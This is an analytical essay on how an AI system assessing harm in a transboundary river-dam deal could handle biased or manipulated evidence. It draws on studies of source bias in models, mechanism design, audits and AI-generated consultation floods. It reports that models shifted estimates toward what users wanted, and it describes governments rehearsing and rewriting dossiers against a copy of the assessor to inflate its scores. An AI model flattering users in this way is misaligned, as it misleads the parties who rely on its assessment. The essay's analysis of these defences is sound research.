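When a source has no track record, a model may rely on the type of source instead. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, buildings and events. When the two versions were attributed to different sources, most models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, and then private individuals and social media users. Repeating the less credible source's version could reverse this preference. Most models also rarely chose "can't be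 answered" when given that option, although nothing in the text settled the question.

A model is right to trust a civil registry over a stranger about a date of birth, because the registry has records and no reason to lie. The same preference for official sources would be a problem in the river assessor. It may cancel out when two governments disagree, but it could lead a model to believe the upstream energy ministry over fishermen who have watched their catch decline. The models in this study are also fairly old, mostly from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 generation.

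Newer models react to whether a statement fits its source. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which AI systems rated the strength of six short policy arguments attributed to different sources. GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument about AI policy 0.64 out of 1 when it was attributed to College Republicans, but 0.36 when the same text was attributed to the antiwar group CODEPINK. It gave a civil-rights argument similar scores under the two names, 0.72 and 0.74. A general dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered the group's scores on both arguments. Loi thinks the mismatch between the argument and the group's expected position is a supported explanation for such cases, though the study did not isolate it from other features of the two groups. GPT-4o showed no sizeable effect of this kind.

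A model with this tendency might give less weight to an upstream government's admission of serious harm because it seems out of character, when it should give the admission more weight. In an earlier, exploratory set of conversations in Loi's paper, Claude Sonnet 4 did both. It lowered its rating of one argument because the argument was unusual for the party, and raised its rating of another because the politician appeared to be abandoning a long-held view. The ratings also concern the strength of an argument, not whether a reported fact is true.

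### From adverts to state dossiers

The closest of these experiments to diplomacy used governments' own media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of 118 million state media articles, which models could search while answering questions on which rival states make competing claims. Searching state media made the answers less factual, whereas searching Wikipedia did not. Answers also differed more between languages when the model searched only the media of the country whose language the user wrote in than when it searched all the claimants' media together. An assessor that read the upstream states' documents in one language and the outside state's in another could have the same problem. Pooling the documents should make its answers more consistent, though they could still be wrong.

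The person asking may also have a preferred result. In *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026), researchers gave models data with a known right answer. The models that were most accurate under neutral instructions were often the most likely to shift their estimates towards what a user wanted, so the paper warns against choosing a model for its accuracy alone. This matters if one of the negotiating states commissions the assessment and writes the instructions.

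A model can recognise a relevant fact about a source and then fail to use it. This weakness appeared in several different tasks, so it probably carries over to state evidence. The size of the error can't be carried over, because none of the experiments used a dossier of hundreds of pages in which the interest of the body that paid for a flow study appears only in a loan agreement in an annex. Such a dossier could be much harder, since length made models less vigilant even with the YouTube transcripts. But a model with a program to do the sums and time to read each document separately might also do better than these tests suggest.

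The way knowledge is divided in the river deal is also untested. The sources in these experiments gave competing answers to the same question. In the river deal, the upstream states supply a flow figure and the outside state supplies a cost figure, and the assessor has to correct them in opposite directions before multiplying them. *Verification Required* (2026) comes closer to the problem of selective evidence. In its game, one AI system chooses what to disclose and another decides which claims to check, but only one system supplies information.

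It is also hard to say how the newest models would do. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 are among the most recent models tested, and many of the others are a year or two older. Progress has been uneven. GPT-6 Sol used track records that GPT-5.4 almost ignored, but it was worse at recognising copied evidence, and newer models in the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues were no better at judging sources.

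A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could write a river dossier with a known harm of 480 and submit the same text several times, attributed to the upstream states, the outside state or a neutral institute. The change in the model's estimate would measure its discount in dollars, which none of the correlations or preference indices can do. They could then move the attribution to page 300 and see how much of the discount remained.

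## What happens once states know how the AI weighs evidence?

Once researchers had measured an assessor's discount in this way, they could adjust it until the assessor's estimates fitted past cases. The adjusted discount would stay accurate only while governments kept writing the same kind of submissions.

Suppose that in past disputes half of the outside states honestly claimed their harm of 480, and the other half had the same harm but claimed three times as much. Claims were then twice the harm on average, so the assessor announces that it will halve them. The exaggerating states double their claims in response. The assessor recalculates its discount from the new claims, and the same thing happens again:

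| Assessor's rule | Honest state claims | Honest state is credited with | Exaggerating state claims | Exaggerating state is credited with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept claims in full | 480 | 480 | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| Divide by 2 | 480 | 240 | 2,880 | 1,440 |
| Divide by 3.5 | 480 | 137 | 5,040 | 1,440 |
| Divide by 5.75 | 480 | 83 | 8,280 | 1,440 |

Each new discount is correct for the claims in the row above it, but only the honest state is worse off because of it. An honest state that understood this would start exaggerating too.

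Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an example from Colombia. Local officials learned the eligibility rule for a public programme, and the manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

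### When some states gain more from exaggerating

Because states exaggerate by different amounts, the assessor can't recover the true harm by subtracting the same amount from every claim. Suppose it receives claims of 700 in harm from two governments. One suffered 650 and added 50. The other suffered 400 and added 300, because it has better modellers or needs the money more.

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses this situation, with sources that differ in what they would report if nobody were judging them and in how easily they can push the report upwards. A high report may reflect either. As the stakes rise, the assessor learns more from reports about who is good at distorting and less about the facts.

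Suppose, for example, that harms vary between states with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 100, and that the amounts by which states exaggerate them vary independently with a standard deviation of 50. Real differences in harm then account for 100² / (100² + 50²), or 80%, of the variation in claims. If higher stakes double all the exaggerations, this share falls to 50%, and if they double again, it falls to 20%.

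Frankel and Kartik also found that showing a report to more readers can make it less informative for those who already had it. This is a problem for an assessor that compares a government's submission with its loan applications. If governments learn about the comparison, they have a reason to distort the applications too, which leaves the bank with worse information.

### Promising to underuse the evidence

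An assessor can reduce the exaggeration by giving claims less weight. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how far it should go. In their model, a state's claim is

*x* = η + *m*βγ

where η (eta) is the true harm and γ (gamma) is the state's ability or willingness to distort. β (beta) is the weight the assessor gives to claims, and *m* measures how easy this kind of evidence is to manipulate. More weight therefore means more exaggeration. The assessor's estimate is

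*y* = β*x* + β₀

where the constant β₀ corrects for the average exaggeration. If harm and γ are unrelated, the average squared error is

(1 − β)² × variance of η + *m*²β⁴ × variance of γ

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences in harm, and the second is the error from exaggeration that still affects the assessment.

In their worked case, *m* is 1 and the two variances are equal. Setting both standard deviations at 100 gives these results:

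| Weight on claims | How the assessor chose it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores claims | 100 |
| 1 | Fits data from before claims counted for anything | 100 |
| 0.68 | Keeps refitting until the weight stops changing | 56 |
| 0.59 | Commits in advance to the best weight | 54 |

The assessor fitted to old data does no better than one that ignores the claims. If it refits after each round, the weight it gives the claims goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settles at 0.68. The weight settles, unlike the discounts in the first table, because this model penalizes exaggeration.

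At a weight of 0.68, the assessor makes the best possible use of the claims it receives. A slightly lower weight uses those claims almost as well, just as a small step away from the bottom of a valley hardly changes your height. But even this small reduction makes every state exaggerate less, so the claims become more informative. The gain outweighs the loss until the weight reaches 0.59.

The assessor will find it hard to keep a promise to give states' claims a weight of 0.59, because once states have responded to that weight, their claims are reliable enough to justify 0.74. If a state claims 100 more than average, the assessor has promised to raise its estimate by 59, although the evidence now justifies 74. If governments expect it to use the higher weight, they will exaggerate more from the start, and the benefit of the promise disappears.

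In this example, the promise reduces the typical error only from 56 to 54. Most of the overall gain comes from expecting manipulation at all. When harm and γ are unrelated, the best weight to promise is always at least about 79% of the weight that refitting would reach. The promise can help far more if the worst-harmed states are the least able to exaggerate. Frankel and Kartik show an extreme case in which the refitted rule is almost useless and the promised rule is almost perfect.

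Their result covers only rules in which the estimate is a linear function of the claim, and it can reverse if the assessor wants to learn γ as well as the harm. It also requires that the assessor's rule influence what states report. If a court and three lenders will read the same dossier, one assessor's promise may not change what the dossier says very much.

Björkegren and colleagues tested a related method with 1,557 people in Kenya. They built an app that recorded how participants used their phones, and offered them money if it classified them as, for example, having a high income. The team had first paid participants to change particular habits, to learn how hard each one was to fake. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones. When participants learned the decision rule, standard machine-learning models became 23% less accurate on average, but a rule that accounted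 for how hard each habit was to fake became only about 8% less accurate.

Nobody can run that experiment on governments, so the assessor would have to judge for itself which evidence is harder to fake and give it more weight. For example, it might weigh a long gauge record shared with a neighbour more heavily than a survey of farmers.

### Rehearsing on a copy

A human arbitrator's reaction to a document is hard to predict. But if the assessor is an AI system that anyone can use, a government can repeatedly test its draft on the same model and revise it before submitting anything.

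In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this with 60 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They gave a language model each paper and an AI-written review of it, and asked it to rewrite the paper without new experiments. One automatic rewrite cost about $0.25 and raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale. Most of the changes were stylistic, and many of the more substantive ones were interpretations that the results did not support. Repeated testing may raise scores further. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) describes earlier work in which an automated process learned which changes of style raised a particular AI judge's scores while keeping the meaning the same.

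These experiments measured scores for quality, and a figure for harm may be harder to move. But a government doesn't need a large effect from any one draft if it can choose among many. Suppose that different truthful wordings of the outside state's dossier produce normally distributed estimates with a mean of 480 and a standard deviation of 40. The highest estimate from 10 drafts would be about 542, from 100 about 580, and from 1,000 about 610. An estimate of 610 is enough to block a deal worth 600, and 1,000 drafts at $0.25 each would cost $250.

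This works only if the differences come from the wording. If the model gives a different answer each time it reads the same text, a lucky result in rehearsal won't carry over to the real assessment. The government also needs the right model and something close to the assessor's instructions.

The upstream states can also test several drafts before submitting one, so some of the effects of this testing may cancel out. A government that writes only one honest draft and submits it will do worse than governments on either side that test theirs.

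### Submissions in bulk

AI also makes it easy to produce large numbers of submissions. Public consultations already have this problem, and two of the best-documented cases come from tobacco regulation.

In 2023 the UK government received 118,756 responses to a consultation on tobacco and vaping. Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026) reports that the health department identified 90,835 of them as fraudulent, and that nearly all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among valid respondents, 79.6% supported the restrictions, but support would have been below 20% if officials had counted every response. Researchers could not establish who organised the campaign.

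The fake responses were crude. IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* reports that they arrived in rapid succession from a small group of internet addresses. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka botları İngiltere'deki elektronik sigara yasağı anketini manipüle etmeye çalıştı* adds that the bots only selected multiple-choice answers, so this case shows automation at scale but not persuasive AI writing.

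The European Commission's 2026 consultation on tobacco rules drew 88,000 responses in a month, when similar consultations usually get fewer than 1,000. Dutch journalists analysed more than 65,000 of them and concluded that AI had written 22,500, or 35%, almost all with one tool from Philip Morris International. These figures come from *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), an account by the National Committee Against Smoking, a French anti-smoking group. The tool asked people a few questions and then wrote a response in the first person. Only one of the eleven "important aspects" that users could choose favoured stricter rules, and in at least 50 responses the tool inserted objections to regulation that the user had not chosen.

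Torbidoni's *Due testate olandesi accusano Philip Morris di aver 'truccato' con l'IA* (2026) reports that Philip Morris rejected the accusation of rigging and said it was contributing to public debate. The Dutch advertising watchdog later found that the campaign fell under the country's ban on tobacco advertising, as Tobacco Reporter's *Dutch Regulator Rules on PMI’s EU Consultation Campaign* (2026) reports. Many people who used the tool probably did oppose the rules. But the company had chosen most of the arguments, so the 22,500 letters contained little more information than the list of options.

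An assessor that counted the letters would miss this. A network of think tanks analysed the same consultation, found objections to the Commission's plans in over 90% of the responses, and called such broad agreement rare. Its analysis did not mention the organised campaigns, according to Centrum.cz's *Komise posbírala desítky tisíc návrhů, jak regulovat nikotin. Co z nich vyplývá?*

Some campaigns use real people's names without permission. A regional air-quality agency in Southern California received more than 20,000 comments against two clean-air rules through an AI-powered platform. The agency contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and most of those who replied said they had not submitted the comments. The agency's board rejected the rules. The Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) attributes the rejection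 to the comments, though the rules also had powerful opponents in the gas industry.

In the river deal, a ministry could use AI in the same way to produce thousands of statements from farmers, each with a different village and a different account of a dry well. The assessor couldn't tell from the text whether the farmers exist or who chose the questions, so it would need to find out by other means.

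### Should the method be secret?

Keeping the weights secret has some support in theory. In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer studied a worker with two tasks who knows which is easier. A worker who can't tell how much each task will count divides effort more evenly between them. Likewise, a government that doesn't know whether the assessor will rely more on flow records or crop surveys has a reason to prepare both properly.

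But a government with a copy of the assessor can discover much of a secret rule. It could test three dossiers that differ only in the harm claimed, 500, 1,000 and 1,500. If the estimates come back as 250, 500 and 750, it has found that the assessor discounts these claims by half. A government with close ties to the AI developer might not need to test. Secrecy would then mostly hide the rule from poorer states.

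Secrecy also reduces trust. Baumann and colleagues complain that academic conferences rarely disclose how they use AI, and say this undermines confidence in peer review. Governments have more at stake than authors, and one that lost under a hidden method could reasonably refuse to accept the result. The usual way to maintain a secret system is to retrain it when people start to game it, but that depends on detecting the gaming, which could take decades in the case of a dam.

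Using several models makes rehearsal harder, especially if the assessor picks them at random after the deadline. The benefit is limited because the models tend to make the same mistakes. In the study by Baumann and colleagues, AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human reviewers' scores. If the errors of five models were correlated at 0.49, averaging them would reduce the typical error by 23%, compared with 55% if the errors were independent. Averaging doesn't protect against a rewrite that sways all the models, and the rewrites in that study raised scores from both GPT and Claude reviewers.

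A limit on length is easy to enforce, but it can make selective evidence worse, because a government that may send only 50 pages will send the 50 that best support its case. Some British ombudsmen are introducing such limits, according to UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*. By one official's estimate, complaints to local authorities there have grown from about two pages to roughly 20 since chatbots became common. It would be better to limit the length of the argument and leave room for raw data in a standard format. Identity checks on individual witnesses may exclude real farmers who lack documents.

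Publishing the rule and holding to it looks like the best of these options, provided that the rule assumes governments will try to exploit it. An AI assessor has an advantage over a human official here, because if its instructions are published and its model version is frozen, anyone with access to the submissions can rerun the assessment and check whether it followed the rule. But publication also makes it easy for governments to test draft dossiers on the model, so the wording of a dossier should affect the estimate as little as possible. One way to do this is to have one model extract the figures and their sources into a fixed form, and to base the estimate only on that form.

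The form could also keep the assessor from going back on a promised weight, because the assessor can't later rely more heavily on details it never saw. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) found that in many situations with two possible actions, such as approving or rejecting a deal, a decision-maker who limits what it can observe does as well as one who can fully commit to its actions.

No published rule will cover every trick, so the assessor will have to revise its rule from time to time. If it just refits the weights to the latest submissions, the weight in Frankel and Kartik's example will drift back to 0.68, because the claims will always seem to deserve more weight than the assessor promised to give them. Each revision has to account for how governments will respond to the new rule.

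## Can rules be designed so that honest reporting pays?

An assessor that revises its rules has to predict how governments will respond, which would be much easier if honest reporting were their best response. Economists have designed payments meant to make it so, but the most obvious payment, compensating the outside state for whatever harm it reports, doesn't achieve this.

Suppose the upstream states must pay the reported harm and will drop the deal if the bill reaches 600. If the true harm is 480, the outside state does best to report 599, which leaves it 119 better off than with no dams. The assessor learns from this report only that the harm is below 600. The result is worse if the outside state doesn't know the deal's value and thinks 600 and 1,000 are equally likely. It will then claim 999, because an even chance of a profit of 519 is worth more than a certain 119. The upstream states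 will drop the deal if it is worth only 600, even though the three states together would have gained from it.

### Paying for the effect on others

In the early 1970s, the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves worked out payments that remove the reward for exaggerating. Baliga and Maskin (2002), in *Mechanism Design for the Environment*, give the general formula, which in words is:

payment to a party = value of the decision to everyone else + a fixed amount

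The fixed amount can depend on anything except that party's own report. In the river deal, everyone else gains 600 if the deal goes ahead and nothing if it doesn't. In Clarke's version the fixed amount is −600, so the outside state pays 600 if its report blocks the deal and nothing otherwise. If the fixed amount is zero, the outside state instead receives the deal's full gain of 600 when the deal goes ahead. Its position, counting both the harm and the payment, is then:

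| True harm | Clarke's version: deal goes ahead | Clarke's version: deal blocked | Full-gain version: deal goes ahead | Full-gain version: deal blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | −480 | −600 | +120 | 0 |
| 700 | −700 | −600 | −100 | 0 |

In both versions the outside state wants to block the deal only if the harm exceeds 600, which is when the deal should fail. Claiming 6,000 instead of 610 changes nothing, because the payment depends on the decision, not the size of the claim. The state therefore does best by reporting honestly, whatever the upstream states report.

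Under Clarke's version, the outside state either suffers a harm of 480 without compensation or pays 600 to be left alone. The full-gain version instead pays the outside state 600, which is more than the harm. To make the upstream states report their gain of 600 honestly, the same formula charges them 480 for the harm they cause. Somebody else must provide the remaining 120, which is the deal's entire net gain. Clarke's version leaves a surplus, because giving the upstream states' 480 to the outside state would again give it a reason to exaggerate. Baliga and Maskin cite a proof that no scheme of this kind always balances its budget.

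The fixed amount leaves some room for compromise. If independent evidence suggested a harm of about 480, the outside state could receive 480 when the deal goes ahead and pay 120 when it blocks the deal. The two outcomes still differ by 600, so honest reporting is still best for the state. But the state would have to pay 120 to keep a river it already has, and an assessor with such good evidence would hardly need the state's report.

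Economists have also found a version whose payments balance, which pays each party for the expected effect of its report on the others rather than the actual effect. It only works if everyone agrees beforehand on how likely each level of harm is, and even then honesty is a party's best policy only if the others are honest too. Governments that disagree about a dam are unlikely to agree on those probabilities.

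Dasgupta and colleagues applied the method to pollution. Each firm reports its clean-up costs and pays a tax equal to the damage from all pollution plus the other firms' clean-up costs, adjusted by a fixed amount. Apart from that fixed amount, the firm's own costs and its tax add up to the cost to society. The firm therefore wants the regulator to minimise the cost to society, and the regulator needs an honest report of the firm's costs to do so.

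In the earlier pollution example, suppose a single firm does all the polluting and must emit exactly the amount that the regulator calculates from its report. Its tax is the total damage, *X*²/2. If it tells the truth, it emits 6 and pays 18 in tax and 18 for cleaning, a total of 36. If it reports half its true costs or double them, the total is 40, whereas reporting half saved it money under the ordinary charge.

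Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the regulator knows the damage and that each firm's costs depend only on facts the firm knows itself. Neither assumption holds in the river deal. If the upstream states report a flow cut of 4%, the formula charges them 4 × 40 = 160 instead of 480, so they gain by lying. Their lie can also force the outside state to lie. If each point really cost 60, the harm would be 720 and the deal should fail, but the formula would give a harm of only 4 × 60 = 240. The outside state would have to triple its cost figure to get the right decision. Charging the upstream states for the flow cut that a gauge later measures would remove their reason to lie, but only if they can't control the gauge.

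### Why would a state agree to take part?

Without any rule, the upstream states can build their dams and keep 600. A rule that charges them 480 for the harm leaves them with 120, so they would do better to refuse it. The outside state might accept even Clarke's version, since it couldn't otherwise prevent the loss of 480. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that the difficulty is general. When two parties bargain with private information and neither can be sure that a deal is worthwhile, no rule can guarantee the right decision, balance the budget and leave both free to refuse to take part.

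Adding more states doesn't solve this, because each can leave the cost to the others. In an example based on Baliga and Maskin's model, three states each get a benefit of 2√*r* from a total pollution cut of *r*, and each unit costs 1. The best total cut is 9. If the states share the cost equally, each gets a benefit of 6 and pays 3, for a net gain of 3. If one stays out, the other two will cut 4 between them, and the absent state gets a benefit of 4 without paying. Each state therefore prefers to stay out if the other two cooperate. Offering better terms to reluctant states would only give the others a reason to be reluctant too. Baliga and Maskin conclude that a government or another authority must compel the parties to take part, but states have no such authority above them.

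A state that can do harm may even charge others for its restraint. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, studied a seller whose sale to one country harms the rest. Suppose three countries might buy a weapon:

| Buyer | Value to the buyer | Harm to A | Harm to B | Harm to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | – | 80 | 60 |
| B | 90 | 70 | – | 50 |
| C | 40 | 50 | 30 | – |

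Every possible sale does more harm than good. The seller announces that if a country refuses to take part, the weapon will go to the buyer that country fears most. To prevent this, A will pay almost 70, B almost 80 and C almost 60. The seller collects about 210 and keeps the weapon, while the most profitable sale, to B, would raise only about 180 from all three. The countries would do better if they all refused, but then any one of them could gain a little by buying the weapon for slightly less than its value.

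Jehiel and colleagues thought that Ukraine's position after the Soviet collapse had some of these features. Ukraine had inherited 176 intercontinental missiles and agreed to give up its nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling the weapons. The model assumes the seller can commit to its threat, even if that means making a sale it might regret. If buyers privately know what the weapon is worth to them and how much harm they would do with it, the seller may sell when it shouldn't, or refuse a sale that would do good.

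For the river assessor, the main lesson is that Clarke's 600 must go to someone with no influence over which deals come up, such as an international fund. If the upstream states received it, they could profit by proposing harmful dams they never meant to build, and would have a reason to exaggerate the damage.

### How small can an audit threat be?

An audit can also make lying unprofitable if the fine is large enough. The outside state gained 119 by claiming 599 instead of 480. If an audit had a 5% chance of exposing this, the fine would have to exceed 119 / 0.05 = 2,380, about five times the true harm, and a sovereign state would probably refuse to pay it.

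*Getting Polluters to Tell the Truth* (Caffera and Dubra, 2006) proposes a scheme in which both the fine and the chance of discovery can be as small as one likes. The regulator asks all the firms in an industry about their clean-up costs and sets the strictest pollution limit that any firm's answer supports. It then inspects one firm, most likely one whose answer supported the loosest limit.

The same idea would apply if the two upstream states each reported the flow cut separately. The assessor takes the larger figure as its estimate. It inspects the state with the smaller figure 90% of the time and the state with the larger figure 10% of the time, or picks one at random if the figures match. If one state honestly reports 12%, the other gains nothing by reporting 4% and risks a fine. If both would report 4%, one of them can report 4.01%, which hardly changes the estimate but lowers that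 state's chance of inspection from 50% to 10%. The other state then has a reason to report a slightly higher figure, and the figures are stable only when both states tell the truth.

The scheme requires at least two sources that know the same fact and don't collude. Caffera and Dubra show that a firm alone in its industry would lie if the threat were small. They acknowledge that firms dealing with the regulator repeatedly might learn to lie together, and say that a regulator that strongly suspects collusion may do best to estimate the costs itself. The upstream states have negotiated a treaty together and could easily agree to report 4%. The scheme would be more useful for two downstream states that measure the same stretch of river and don't trust each other.

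In *Referee Report on “Getting Polluters to Tell the Truth”*, a reviewer for an economics journal doubted that firms ever have identical costs or that an audit could reveal those costs exactly. As a partial answer, Caffera and Dubra's paper suggests letting firms choose from a list of possible costs and counting any choice close to the truth as honest. River inspectors would also have to accept reports that are close to the truth, and they would still need permission to enter the country.

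### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The best evidence that such rules work outside theory comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator on 473 plants, about half of which they randomly assigned to a new system. It made four changes:

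- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees, less than a proper audit usually cost.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how well their readings matched those of the colleges.

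Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, fine solid matter in the air. Repeat measurements put the share at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit:

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

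Across all pollutants, the new system made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest auditors. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* translates this into a 28% cut.

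Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, but that comparison was not randomised.

According to J-PAL, Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015, using software that gives officials and auditors no choice. India's government issued national audit rules in August 2025. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that these rules also provide for random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

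States could copy much of this. The upstream and outside states could pay into a common fund, draw hydrologists by lot from a list that neither side controls, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the measurements. Under these rules, Laos could not have picked Pöyry, a company that stood to gain from the Xayaburi dam. But Gujarat's regulator could punish plants, and in the year before the experiment about a tenth of them had their utilities cut off. Nobody can do that to a state, though a bank financing a dam could withhold the loan until the hydrologists had access.

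### Scoring reports against each other

If nobody can check the truth, the assessor could still reward sources whose reports agree. This is called *peer prediction*, and *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) credits the idea to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser.

Suppose two survey teams separately judge whether a dam's harm is serious. Serious and minor harm are equally likely, and each team has an 80% chance of judging correctly. A team that finds serious harm should expect the other team to find it too with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. If the assessor pays for matching reports and the other team is honest, the team has a 68% chance of being paid if it tells the truth and a 32% chance if it lies. But the teams can guarantee payment by agreeing to always report serious harm.

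Some designs make honesty pay better than any other stable pattern of reports. However, *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* notes that people in laboratory experiments don't always tell the truth, even under peer prediction. The method suits the river deal poorly. The two upstream states could both report 4% and match perfectly. The outside state's report can't be scored against theirs because its cost per point gives no information about the flow. Any prize for matching would also have to compete with a deal worth 600.

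Occasional checks against the truth may work better alone than combined with peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compared the two approaches. For several well-known peer-prediction designs, the combination needed at least as many checks as spot-checking alone to make honesty more rewarding than not investigating. Sources can match each other with little effort by reporting something superficial, such as a document's length. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) points out that part of this comparison assumes investigating takes no effort, but accepts that low-effort signals could be a serious problem for peer prediction. An assessor with a small budget should probably spend it on direct checks, such as a gauge.

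Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, combined random checks with Clarke's charge and tested the result on AI systems. Six agents each stated how likely their own contribution was to be relevant, and a coordinator selected the top two. The Brier score is a standard way to reward honest probabilities. It equals 1 − (*r* − *y*)², where *r* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the contribution proves relevant and 0 if not. But an agent that believes the probability is 60% and states 66% loses only 0.0036 on average, so it gains by lying if the lie gets it selected and selection is worth 0.1.

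The full scheme deducts the value of being selected, adds Clarke's charge for displacing another agent, and pays according to outcomes checked at random. When selection was the only reward, the agents raised their stated probabilities by 0.218 on average. The researchers then gave agents a tool that showed the expected payoff of each possible report:

| Payment rule | Agents whose report crossed the selection cut-off | Average distance from own belief | Same selection as with honest reports |
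|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 75.3% | 0.325 | 0% |
| Brier score, less the value of selection | 2.1% | 0.007 | 92.5% |
| Full scheme | 0.8% | 0.014 | 85.5% |

Most of the improvement came from deducting the value of selection. The full scheme was more robust when agents calculated their payoffs imprecisely, but the simpler rule reproduced the honest selection more often.

Neither rule transfers easily to governments. To deduct the value of selection, the assessor would have to know accurately how much a state gains from the assessor's decision, and take that amount away. In Zhou and colleagues' simulations, an error of only 5% in the value cut the rate of correct selections to 46.5% under the full scheme and about 15% under the simpler rule. Checking only a tenth of the outcomes also made payments 15 to 30 times more variable, because each check counts ten times as much. For a state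 that builds one large dam in a generation, the payment would depend heavily on chance. The method might work better inside the assessor, if several AI agents read the dossiers and compete for a final reader's attention, since the operator controls all their rewards.

### Making each side back its claim

A contract can make a government bear the risk that its own claim is wrong. Suppose the upstream states would gain 600 from a deal and say the harm will be nil. The assessor asks them to sign an indemnity, a promise to pay for any harm. If they believe their claim, the promise costs them almost nothing. If they privately expect a harm of 480, they will still sign, because the deal leaves them with 120. If they expect 700, they will refuse. Their signature shows that they expect the harm to be below 600, which is what the assessor needs to know, but not that the harm is nil.

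This works only if the payment depends on harm that someone later measures, but the outside state has a reason to exaggerate that measurement. The contract could instead require the upstream states to pay 40 for each percentage point of flow lost at an agreed gauge. They would then pay 480 for a 12% cut, whatever they had forecast. A second gauge above the dams would help separate the dams' effect from a drought's. Since the payment wouldn't depend on crop losses, farmers would still have a reason to adapt.

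The price per point is still open to dispute. If the outside state insists on 90, the bill comes to 1,080 and a good deal fails. Offering protection in kind can test this claim. Suppose the upstream states offer either 400 in cash or a guaranteed release of water that restores 8 of the 12 points. If each point costs the outside state 90, the water is worth 720 and the state should take it. At 40 per point, the water is worth only 320 and the state should take the cash. The choice shows whether the true cost is above or below 50. Even an offer of water alone makes exaggerating less attractive, because water that farmers can't use is worth much less than spare cash.

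A government that prefers cash to extra water isn't necessarily exaggerating the harm, since the water may not bring back a fishery, or the government may doubt that its neighbour will open the gates in a drought. A physical promise is at least easy to monitor. For example, the agreement on Itaipu limited how fast the dam could change the river's level, and Argentina could check this with its own instruments.

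Collecting money from a state is harder. Ukraine was late in paying even its share of the Bystroe inquiry, and the claims against Iraq succeeded partly because the UN could take a share of its oil revenue. An indemnity is more credible if the upstream states give up control of the money before the dams fill. They could post a bank guarantee, as Gujarat's regulator required of about 3% of the plants in its experiment. Or the companies buying the dams' electricity could pay part of each bill into an account that neither side controls, and the money would be released once the gauge readings were available.

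The upstream states may refuse an unlimited indemnity for ordinary reasons, such as fear of a hostile tribunal. The assessor could then propose a capped one, covering only the first two points of flow lost beyond the 4% they forecast. At 40 per point, they could lose at most 80. If the gauge is agreed and 600 is at stake, and they still refuse, they probably don't believe their own forecast.

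## What should the AI report when the evidence cannot be trusted?

If the governments won't sign a contract that tests their claims, the assessor still has to report on the harm. It can give them a range and list the assumptions behind it. A single figure would hide how little the assessor knows, since earlier methods gave 360, 756 and 940 from the same two submissions, and each is defensible.

### From two claims to a range

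Suppose the assessor assumes only that each side errs in its own favour. The upstream states' figures are then lower limits and the outside state's are upper limits, so the harm lies between 80 and 1,800. Any narrower range needs a further fact or assumption:

| What the assessor adds | Flow cut | Cost per point | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% to 20% | 20 to 90 | 80 to 1,800 |
| The reservoirs can hold back at most 15% of the flow | 4% to 15% | 20 to 90 | 80 to 1,350 |
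| Independent data put the flow cut at 12% | 12% | 20 to 90 | 240 to 1,080 |
| An independent survey puts the cost at 40 | 4% to 20% | 40 | 160 to 800 |
| Neither side misstates either factor more than threefold | 6.7% to 12% | 30 to 60 | 200 to 720 |

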